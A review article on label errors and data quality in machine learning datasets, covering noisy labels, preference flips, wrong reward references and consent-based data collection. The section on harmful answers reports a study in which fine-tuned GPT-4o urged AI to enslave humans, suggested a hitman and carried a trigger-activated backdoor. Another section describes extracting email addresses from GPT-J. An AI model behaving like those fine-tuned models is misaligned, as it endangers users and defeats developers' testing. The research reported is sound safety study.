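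Chew and colleagues found some support for this view. When they treated the consensus as correct, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous sentence pairs as for others. When they counted an error only if annotators later rejected their own label, ambiguous pairs had slightly fewer errors, because people stood by their readings even when others disagreed. The researchers conclude that disagreement on this task mostly reflects stable differences between people.

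But a stable difference may still be unreasonable. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two annotators may agree because they use the same poor shortcut, or disagree because one knows the subject better. Four annotators are also very few, and in the second round the variation between sentence pairs was almost as large as that between judges. Keeping every answer does not fix a poorly chosen group either. If nine of ten annotators misunderstand a dialect, recording a nine-to-one split preserves their misunderstanding.

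Annotators may disagree because an item fits more than one label or because one of the labels is wrong, and both can happen in the same dataset. In RVL-CDIP, 1.5% of pages fitted more than one category and would benefit from a second label. Another 3.8% had a label that did not fit when a better one was available, and keeping the old label as an alternative opinion would preserve a mistake. Asking annotators to explain their choices and review them later helps to distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises when people rate a language model's replies for fine-tuning.

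### Finding wrong labels

Checking every label by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to find the errors automatically. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published a widely used method, called confident learning, in 2021. A developer trains a model on part of the dataset and uses it to predict labels for examples it did not train on. The method flags an example as a possible error when the model gives a different category a higher probability than it gives that category, on average, for examples already labelled with it. If pages labelled "memo" get an average memo probability of 90%, the method flags a page labelled "letter" that has a memo probability of 95%. Northcutt and colleagues also found that correcting the labels in a test set can change which model ranks highest.

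The method works best when errors are rare and scattered, because the model can then learn the right rule from the other labels. It did poorly on RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach applied it with 11 models, and its estimates of the error rate in the test set ranged from 2% to 6%, while their reviewers had judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. It found 10.5% to 22.8% of those labels. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the 11 models on the original labels, probably because that model had learned the errors best. The method was still better than checking pages at random, since 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged had a wrong or doubtful label.

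Methods for finding label errors also perform poorly on images. Most of the errors that Penquitt and colleagues found in their four datasets were unlabelled objects, which are harder to find than wrong categories because there is no label to check. The researchers tested three specialised detection methods on these real errors and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. The methods scored between 10% and 37%. A simpler method scored between 34% and 59%. It listed the objects that a model had detected but the dataset lacked, starting with those the model was most confident about. Earlier studies had mostly tested specialised methods on artificially added errors, where the methods performed well.

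An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), looked only at pedestrians in KITTI, a dataset used in research on self-driving cars. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or in the wrong place, and even the best detection methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

A model that never trained on the dataset may be better at detecting wrong labels, because it cannot have learned the dataset's mistakes. Larson and Leach recommend including such models in audits as a comparison, and their results suggest how well one might perform. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given options, agreed with 72.1% of all the RVL-CDIP test labels when given the page images, and with 79.0% of those that the reviewers considered correct. These figures imply that it disagreed with about 79% of the wrong or doubtful labels,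 several times the share that confident learning found. But it also disagreed with about 7,400 correct labels, so people would have to check more than 11,000 of the 40,000 pages, and about two-thirds of those checks would be false alarms.

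## Wrong answers and preferences in language model fine-tuning

The labels in fine-tuning data are harder to check than category labels such as "letter" or "memo". A label may be a page of medical advice, a choice between two replies or the answer to a difficult mathematics problem, and an error affects the model differently in each case. A model that learns from example answers imitates a wrong one word by word. A mistaken choice between two replies raises the score of the worse one. When a program rewards solutions that match a reference answer, a wrong reference misleads the model only if some of the model's own attempts produce the same wrong answer.

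### Wrong example answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested how wrong answers in fine-tuning data affect GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on sets of 6,000 examples from one of four fields, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. The wrong answers were obviously wrong in some sets and subtly wrong in others, except in code, which had only obvious errors. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in its field. The table shows the percentage of answers it graded poor or dangerous after training with obvious errors.

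| Correct training examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 85 | 77 | 90 |
| 25% | 29 | 58 | 56 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When half the fine-tuning examples were wrong, only about a tenth of the model's answers were bad. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had already learned most of the right answers in pretraining. Another is that the researchers tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. An error with a probability of 40% may never appear in such a test, but a chatbot that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities would often make it.

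Ouyang and colleagues conclude that a model needs at least 50% correct data to perform well reliably. In their results, they call the effect of 10–25% wrong examples insignificant, and the grades support this. In their abstract, however, they write that the same proportions "dramatically degrade" performance.

Fine-tuning made the answers worse in another way. The grader rated 89 of the original GPT-4o's finance answers excellent, but only 16 after training on 90% correct data and 17 after training on 50% correct data, so the wrong examples probably did not cause this loss. The correct examples may simply have been less thorough than what GPT-4o writes without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on entirely correct examples would have shown whether this was the cause, but the researchers used the original GPT-4o as their 100% point instead.

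Subtle errors seemed to do less harm. When 75% of the examples were subtly wrong, 6% of finance answers, 10% of legal answers and 22% of health answers were poor or dangerous, well below the figures for obvious errors. But the grader may also have missed subtle mistakes in the answers. One model trained mostly on subtle errors wrote that US patents still go to the first person to invent something. They now go to the first to file, but a grader unfamiliar with patent law would miss the mistake.

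### Harmful answers on unrelated subjects

Training on bad advice in one field can produce bad advice in others. Ouyang and colleagues also asked their models questions unrelated to the training data. Models trained on finance data with 90% obvious errors gave harmful replies 22.5% of the time, compared with 38.9% for those trained with 90% subtle errors. One finance model recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. The rate of harmful replies fell to between 5% and 10% when 75% of the training examples were wrong, and to zero when 50% or fewer were.

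In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, an experiment they first reported in 2025. The answers all contained security flaws and did not mention them. One answer, for example, copied a file and then let any user change the copy. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. Asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user fed up with her husband.

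Across eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

They compared the insecure-code model with models trained on three other kinds of data:

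- similar coding requests with secure answers
- examples of complying with harmful requests
- the same insecure code, but in reply to users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class

None of the three produced similar behaviour. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the request differed. The researchers therefore suspect the apparent intent behind the answers, not just their content, causes the effect. The model trained to comply with harmful requests also behaved differently from the insecure-code model, which usually still refused such requests.

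Training data without code can also produce the effect. In another experiment, the data consisted of number sequences that GPT-4o had continued under an instruction to be evil. The researchers deleted the instruction, but the sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A model trained on them gave harmful answers too, mainly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Betley and colleagues also describe later studies in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips led to harmful answers up to 40% of the time.

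### How broad the effect is

The two studies of GPT-4o had conflicting results on code. Ouyang and colleagues found no harmful replies to unrelated questions from any model trained on bad code, even when 90% of the code was wrong. They suggest that coding has too little in common with moral questions for errors to spread from one to the other, but Betley and colleagues' results contradict this.

Differences in how the two teams sampled answers may explain much of the difference in results. Betley and colleagues tested at temperature 1, which reproduces the model's own probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 20% appears a fifth of the time. At temperature 0, which Ouyang and colleagues used, a more probable harmless answer would usually appear instead. The 10% of correct code in Ouyang and colleagues' study is a less likely explanation. In follow-up work that Betley and colleagues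 cite, the effect required at least 75% insecure examples, well below the 90% in that study.

Other results suggest that the effect is less general than the most alarming answers imply. It is stronger when the model answers in a format close to the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had shown no effect before. Most of the training sets also came at least partly from language models. In one study, wrong answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the affected models tended to become incoherent as well.

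If a model trained on bad financial advice tells a user to pour water on burning oil, it may simply have learned to give bad advice. A wish to enslave humanity is further from its training data. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict harm in practice, and a rate measured on eight selected questions is weak evidence of how a model behaves in everyday conversations.

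Still, the effect is real and not limited to one set of questions. The insecure-code models also did worse on two established tests, one of ethical choices in text-based games and one of common falsehoods. The effect does not depend on the safety training that companies add after pretraining, since a model without that training showed it too. One proposed cause is that the same internal features cause many kinds of bad behaviour, so training that strengthens a feature through one kind makes the others more likely. OpenAI researchers found such a feature, which they called a "toxic persona". They also showed that further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the problem, even when the examples came from a different field.

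A developer who tested the model only on the fine-tuning task would miss this misbehaviour. An attacker could exploit it, and Betley and colleagues also built a version of the model that misbehaved only when a trigger was present.

### What a flipped preference does

Example answers show a model what to write. Preferences only say which of two replies is better. Developers often use them to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, and then train the language model to write replies that score well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

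P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

Randomly flipped labels pull the apparent preference towards an even split. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how this distorts the scores in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. If annotators would prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time but 20% of the labels are flipped, the labels favour A only 74% of the time, and the gap between the two replies' scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. Reply A still scores higher, but the training signal is weaker.

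The smaller gap carries over to the finished language model. Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight β, that keeps the model close to its earlier version. The best solution then multiplies the earlier odds of writing A rather than B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

With β at 1, correct labels multiply the odds by 9 and the noisy ones by only 2.8.

Individual flipped labels can also have an outsized influence. During training, a label's effect on the gap between two responses' scores is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the reward model already gives that label. If the model scores response A three points above response B, and A is in fact better, a correct label has a weight of about 0.05 and a flipped one about 0.95, or 20 times as much. The same is true of DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues propose a different loss that almost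 ignores a label when the model strongly disagrees with it. This protects the model from flipped labels, but it also weakens correct labels on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

Real flips are unlikely to be purely random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as the length of the replies, because long replies are more tiring to judge. Errors concentrated on one kind of reply can reverse the ranking. If 60% of annotators pick the worse of two long replies, the best-fitting reward gap between the better reply and the worse one is about −0.4, so the reward model learns to score the worse one higher.

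Majority votes hide disagreement in fine-tuning too. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that training treats a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives disputed pairs less weight. If all five annotators are equally reliable, its measure of agreement is 1 for the unanimous vote and only 0.03 for the split one. The method assumes that every pair has one true preference, so it treats a lasting difference in taste much like carelessness.

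### Noise in public preference datasets

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched five public datasets for doubtful labels using software based on confident learning, the method that performed poorly on the scanned documents in RVL-CDIP.

| Dataset | Who judged the replies | Number of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
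| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These errors are suspected, not confirmed, and the two highest figures are doubtful. If 47.8% of the labels in SHP were flipped at random, the dataset would contain almost no information about which reply was better. More likely, the software could not predict people's choices and flagged many reasonable ones. The low figures are no more certain, because the method misses errors that a model has learned to repeat. Wang and colleagues put the usual share of noisy pairs at 20% to 40%, citing a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler.

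To measure the harm from wrong labels, Pan and colleagues took the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, treated their labels as correct, and flipped some of those used for training. They compared ordinary training with their own method, which leaves out examples whose labels conflict with the scores of similar replies. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary training produced a reward model that explained 64% of the variation in the test labels, and their method raised this to 77%.

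The language models trained with these reward models differed less. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the safety score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 0.727 to 0.745, and on a second safety test it rose from 0.217 to 0.268. These gains reflect only the damage that a better method can repair, and the flips may have done more. The harm was much larger in a study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, where, according to Xu and colleagues, 10% more flipped labels cut the model's win rate in comparisons by 30%.

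### Wrong reference answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can avoid human preferences because a program can check the result. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 to each one whose final answer matches the reference and 0 to the rest. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm for it, GRPO, compares the solutions to the same problem:

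advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions match the reference, each of the 4 has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If none match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer inactive if the model never produces it, in which case it only wastes the model's attempts. They call it active if the model sometimes makes the same mistake. Training then rewards the mistake and penalises correct solutions.

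In 2025, several teams reported that this kind of training hardly needs correct references. Shao and colleagues trained a model only on supposedly wrong answers, and its accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 came within 5% of that achieved by training on correct answers. They suggested that training mostly brings out reasoning patterns the model learned in pretraining.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked solutions by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a program had marked as incorrect, and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases the program rejected the right value because it was written in another form, such as 4√2 written as a decimal.

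To remove the correct answers, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. They checked the supposedly wrong answers against these lists, first using a program that tests mathematical equivalence and then using GPT-5. They inspected samples by hand and improved GPT-5's instructions until a sample of 100 contained no errors. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. The true share of correct answers may have been higher, because they had found eight in an initial sample of 20. If the share were 16.4%, a sample of that size would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time.

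After training on the cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5% lower on AMC problems than after training on correct answers. It was no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting an answer, right or wrong, in the required box. Much of the improvement that earlier studies found from training on wrong answers could therefore have come from the model learning the answer format.

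Smaller amounts of noise also lowered performance. The loss was 1.5% with 10% wrong answers and grew steadily to 9.8% when all the answers were wrong. The model's solutions to AIME problems shrank from an average of 1,343 tokens to 932. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Most of the wrong answers in this experiment were active, since the same model had produced them. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct answers, because it was rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make. Random numbers between 1 and 1,000 did more harm, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. A model can match such a number by luck, so training may have rewarded guessing.

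### The BIRD corrections

Errors generated by a model may differ from those people make, so Zhu and Kang also examined BIRD, a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries. They randomly sampled 600 of its training examples. One researcher proposed a correction where needed, a second checked it, and a third settled disagreements, which happened only twice. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

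Zhu and Kang then trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. They tested the models on a separate part of BIRD in which another group had corrected about a third of the questions. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate.

Although 62% of the examples were faulty, the loss may not have been larger because some faulty examples do no harm. The reward depends on whether the model's query returns the same result as the reference query, and a faulty reference query can sometimes return the right result. The models may never match other faulty queries, so those would have no effect on training. The result covers one dataset and a small sample, but it shows that ordinary human mistakes can reduce the performance of even very large models.

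### Methods that reduce the damage

Some researchers have had more success with noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies errors by the checking program instead of errors in the reference answers. Such errors are common. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38% of the answers that a program rejected were correct.

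If the program accepts a wrong solution with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, the developer can replace each reward R with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ at 10% and ρ₁ at 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14, so the average reward is exactly 1 for correct solutions and exactly 0 for wrong ones. A second correction, PGFC, adjusts the training step and requires only ρ₁. When Cai and colleagues added errors at these rates, models trained with either correction performed nearly as well as models trained without errors. With a real checking program, PGFC raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 41.1% to 43.1%. The researchers estimated ρ₁ by having a small language model re-examine some of the rejected solutions.

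Zhu and Kang tested PGFC and four other improved algorithms on data in which 50% of the references were wrong. None consistently beat plain GRPO, and all were 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than GRPO trained on correct data, even though PGFC was given the true noise rate. On BIRD, PGFC made one model worse.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. A checking program that makes occasional mistakes still rewards correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so training still favours the correct answer on average. If the reference answer is wrong, however, the program always rejects the correct solution and accepts the same wrong one, and rescaling the rewards cannot reveal which was right.

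The remaining option is to replace the reference. Yang and colleagues automatically replace it with the model's own most common answer to the problem, but only if that answer has stayed the same over several rounds of training and a growing share of solutions reach it. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 24.8 before training.

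| Wrong references | Inactive | Inactive, with replacement | Active | Active, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

How robust training looks depends on the comparison. Even with 70% active errors, the model scored about 10 points higher than before training. But with inactive errors, raising the share of wrong references from 10% to 50% lowered the score by more than 8 points, and replacement recovered all of that loss.

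Replacement works because the model learns skills from the correct references that carry over to the other problems, so its most common answer to a mislabelled problem is often right. When 90% of the references were active errors, too little correct data remained, and the method barely brought the model back to its starting score. Yang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics problems, and they had added the errors themselves. In a dataset like BIRD, where a question may be ambiguous, a model's most common answer could repeat the misreading that produced the faulty reference.

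## How collecting data without consent affects accuracy and bias

Many image datasets contain photographs of people who never agreed to take part. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that relying on such datasets makes AI models less fair and less accurate. But consent does not change what a file contains, so the training program computes the same loss for a photograph, and changes the parameters by the same amount, whether or not the developer had permission to use it.

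Collecting data without consent can cause errors indirectly, because scraping produces a different dataset from asking people for their data. A developer who scrapes usually has no contact with anyone who could correct a mistake. The sample consists of whatever people have posted online, and it may include private or illegal material that a model later reproduces. Asking for consent can also bias the sample, since the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

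### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Like LAION-400M, DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, is a table of web addresses and captions for images. Its 12.8 billion entries were drawn from Common Crawl's archives of 2014 to 2022. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a random 0.1% of them, or 12.8 million entries. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sampled images would no longer download, but their captions were still in the table. The table also keeps a wrong caption after the website corrects it.

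People can ask for their data to be removed, but they first have to discover that it is there. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a similar dataset, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. The audit covered personal information and did not count wrong captions, so it does not show how many errors go uncorrected for these reasons.

When researchers don't contact the people in photographs, they also have to guess things that only those people know. Most research on fairness in computer vision uses images whose subjects never stated their own gender or ethnicity, according to Xiang and colleagues, so researchers infer both from the picture. Guessing gender by hair length would mislabel many long-haired men. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, also often got the gender of people with unstereotypical hairstyles wrong,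 although this does not show where in its training data the association between hairstyle and gender came from.

### Who appears in the pictures

Web images come disproportionately from rich countries. The table compares three well-known datasets collected without their subjects' consent to three collected with it. The regional figures for COCO, MIAP and FACET are estimates. CCv1 and CCv2 are collections of videos, and FHIBE is the dataset Xiang and colleagues built at Sony AI. A higher diversity score means more varied images.

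| Dataset | Subjects consented | From Africa | From North America | Visual diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | No | 3.0% | 48.3% | 86 |
| MIAP | No | 1.7% | 42.8% | 151 |
| FACET | No | 2.8% | 7.7% | 94 |
| CCv1 | Yes | 0% | 100% | 29 |
| CCv2 | Yes | 0% | 7.7% | 42 |
| FHIBE | Yes | 44.7% | 6.0% | 70 |

Consent alone does not make a dataset representative. Everyone in CCv1 agreed to take part, but all of its videos come from North America. FHIBE has many African subjects because its makers set out to recruit people worldwide.

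An average can hide the effect of such gaps. Suppose that a face recognition model makes errors on 2% of the people in a group that makes up 95% of the test set, and on 20% of the remaining 5%. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1% = 2.9%

The overall error rate of 2.9% is close to the majority's 2%, although the minority's is 20%. If the developer cut the majority's error rate to 1% while the minority's rose to 30%, the overall rate would fall to 2.45%, and the model would appear to have improved. Training can favour the same trade-off because the loss is also averaged over the examples.

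Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, including finding faces in a picture and deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The models more often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. They more often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry.

Under-representation probably explains part of this pattern, but the results varied by model. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another detector, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of men of European ancestry. (FHIBE records pronouns, which stand in for gender here.) RetinaFace also had trouble detecting bald people, which helps to explain why it found women's faces more reliably than men's. Adding more photographs of men might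 not fix that unless enough of them showed bald men.

Different test sets can show opposite biases. In tests of software that detects people, accuracy was higher for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that one model's errors depended on how much of the body was visible. Among images that showed most of the body, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant.

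Error rates for small groups are also hard to measure. FHIBE contains 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. If a model gets 20% of a group's images wrong, and its errors are independent, it has a 0.8⁹, or about 13%, chance of making no mistakes on nine images, so a developer could miss a serious problem.

### Abuse images and identity documents

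In December 2023, Stanford University researchers reported that LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion links to images with captions, included child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected instances they found, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. Developers had used the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Until then, anti-abuse researchers had thought that some generators produced such images only by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the models had trained directly on abuse images.

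LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a version without the detected links. The suspected images were about one in 1.5 million, too few to noticeably change the result of an ordinary accuracy test. Such a test also does not measure the harm to the children in them. Requiring consent from every adult in a picture and accepting no pictures of children makes a dataset much less likely to include such material. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues also inspected every image and compared its hash with a database of known abuse images.

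In CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found credit cards, passports, driving licences and US Social Security numbers, as well as birth certificates and health information about children. In their 0.1% sample, they also found 168 résumés that they could match to a public profile or news report about the same person. That scales to 168,000 in the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because a keyword search misses some résumés and many people have no public profile to match.

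CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that its automatic detector missed at least 100 million real faces. Blurring seems to make little difference to accuracy, since CommonPool's makers trained models with and without it and got similar results. This agrees with the test on résumés in RVL-CDIP, where replacing the personal details changed none of the classifier's predictions.

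### Personal data that models repeat

A model that reproduces someone's real email address exposes that person's data without making an error. An invented address is false but usually exposes nobody. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address is real. Researchers therefore have to check the output against the training data to tell the two cases apart.

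The same study did this with GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails. The attack required no special access and no knowledge of whose data the model was trained on.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models, with 170 million and 629 million parameters, that had also trained on the Enron emails. They leaked much less than GPT-J-6B, reproducing very few email addresses and no phone numbers. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. These two are also much smaller than GPT-J-6B, so the comparison does not show whether size or design accounts for the lower leakage.

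Neither result measures how often current commercial chatbots leak data. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted personal information from ChatGPT and near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. They also cite evidence that deleting some personal details from training data can make a model memorise more of those that remain.

### How asking for consent can skew a sample

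Hospitals have studied the effects of consent for much longer than AI developers, because medical researchers often need permission to use patients' records. An opt-in rule lets researchers use a record only if the patient agrees, while an opt-out rule lets them use it unless the patient objects.

The size of the distortion depends on how much consent rates differ between groups. If a condition affects a share s of all patients, a share c of them consent, and a share d of the other patients consent, then the condition's share in the dataset is

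s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × d)

Suppose 20% of patients have dementia, and 20% of those patients opt in, compared with 40% of the others. People with dementia then make up only 11% of the dataset, and recruiting more patients in the same way does not change this. Under an opt-out rule, if 90% of people with dementia and 98% of the others stay in, their share is about 19%, close to the true 20%.

De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. In the opt-in studies, an average of 84% of people agreed, but the rates varied widely. In the one study that tried both rules, the consent rate was 21% with opt-in and 95.6% with opt-out. Opt-in also produced more bias, as the people who agreed were more likely to be male and had more education and higher incomes.

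In two other hospital studies, large numbers of patients did not give consent. In *REPRESENT*, which covered more than 40,000 patients admitted to hospital in Switzerland in one year, 64% did not consent. Those who did were older and better off, and were more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease but less likely to have dementia or problems with drugs. *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias* reports that, of 5,730 patients invited to take part in a Dutch heart clinic's records programme, 2,378 agreed, 1,907 did not and 1,445 never responded. An opt-in rule also excludes those who never responded, although some of them might have had no objection.

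Using only data from people who consent can remove a whole category of cases. In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) revisited a study of how well the health service had treated rich and poor women with breast cancer. They had originally used all the medical records without consent, which the rules then allowed, and had asked for consent only later, for a questionnaire. When they kept only the women who had consented, none of the remaining patients had cancer that had already spread when they first saw a doctor. A model trained on the consenting women's records would have had no examples of advanced disease to learn from.

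This bias is hard to correct. *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures* cites a review that found such biases in many studies, but not always in the same direction. A correction that works for one hospital may therefore make another's data worse.

### Which websites opt out

Scraping for AI mostly works on an opt-out basis. A website can list the crawlers it does not want in its robots.txt file, although a crawler can ignore it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues surveyed the websites behind three AI training datasets. They found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample, as Lawenda (2026) recounts in *Who sets the consent signal?*. Honouring opt-outs therefore removes a larger share of the text than of the sites.

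Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in October 2026, using lists from Common Crawl for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Between 0.7% (Germany) and 3.8% (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. These lists miss sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. In Slovakia, the only country where Lawenda could check, this leaves out about a third of the opt-outs.

Companies that host websites or online shops often write the robots.txt file for their customers, and their default settings accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Between 60% and 95% of a company's sites had the opt-out when it was on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. The presence or absence of an opt-out is therefore weak evidence of whether an author consents.

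Reputable news sites opt out of AI crawling far more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,179 reputable news sites with 493 sites known for misinformation, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among the reputable sites, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Among the misinformation sites, 9.1% did.

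If a developer left out every site that blocked any AI crawler, 1,271 reputable sites and 448 misinformation sites would remain, and the share of misinformation sites in this collection would rise from 13% to 26%. This exaggerates the likely effect, because many sites block only some crawlers and the collection does not have the same mix as the web. But it shows how respecting publishers' wishes could make a training set less reliable.

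### What honouring opt-outs costs a language model

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how respecting websites' opt-outs from AI crawling affects a model's performance. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full dataset and another on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens for each.

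The model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, and the model that did not averaged 42.5%. Without one of those tests, Winogrande, the model that respected opt-outs was 0.3 points behind. Both differences are tiny. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

Opt-outs cause only a limited loss of knowledge, partly because text often exists in several places. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with the *New York Times*. After the newspaper's site and the others that opted out were removed, the figure was still 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. An opt-out removes a website's pages but not other people's copies of them, so it also gives authors limited protection.

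The performance loss from respecting opt-outs was larger on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that news articles help a model resist such claims, which would fit the gap between reputable and misinformation sites, but they did not establish the cause.

Medical publishers were also among the sites that opted out. In a longer experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites, then continued for another 100 billion tokens with or without the missing medical pages. Adding the pages raised the score on medical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a mixture of health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter training run, adding them slightly lowered the first score and barely raised the second, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

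Leaving out the blocked sites also reduced memorisation. When the researchers gave the models the openings of *New York Times* articles, the longest passage that matched the original was on average 8% shorter for the model trained without those sites. That model answered 27.5% of factual questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the other model, but with 1,000 questions this difference could be due to chance.

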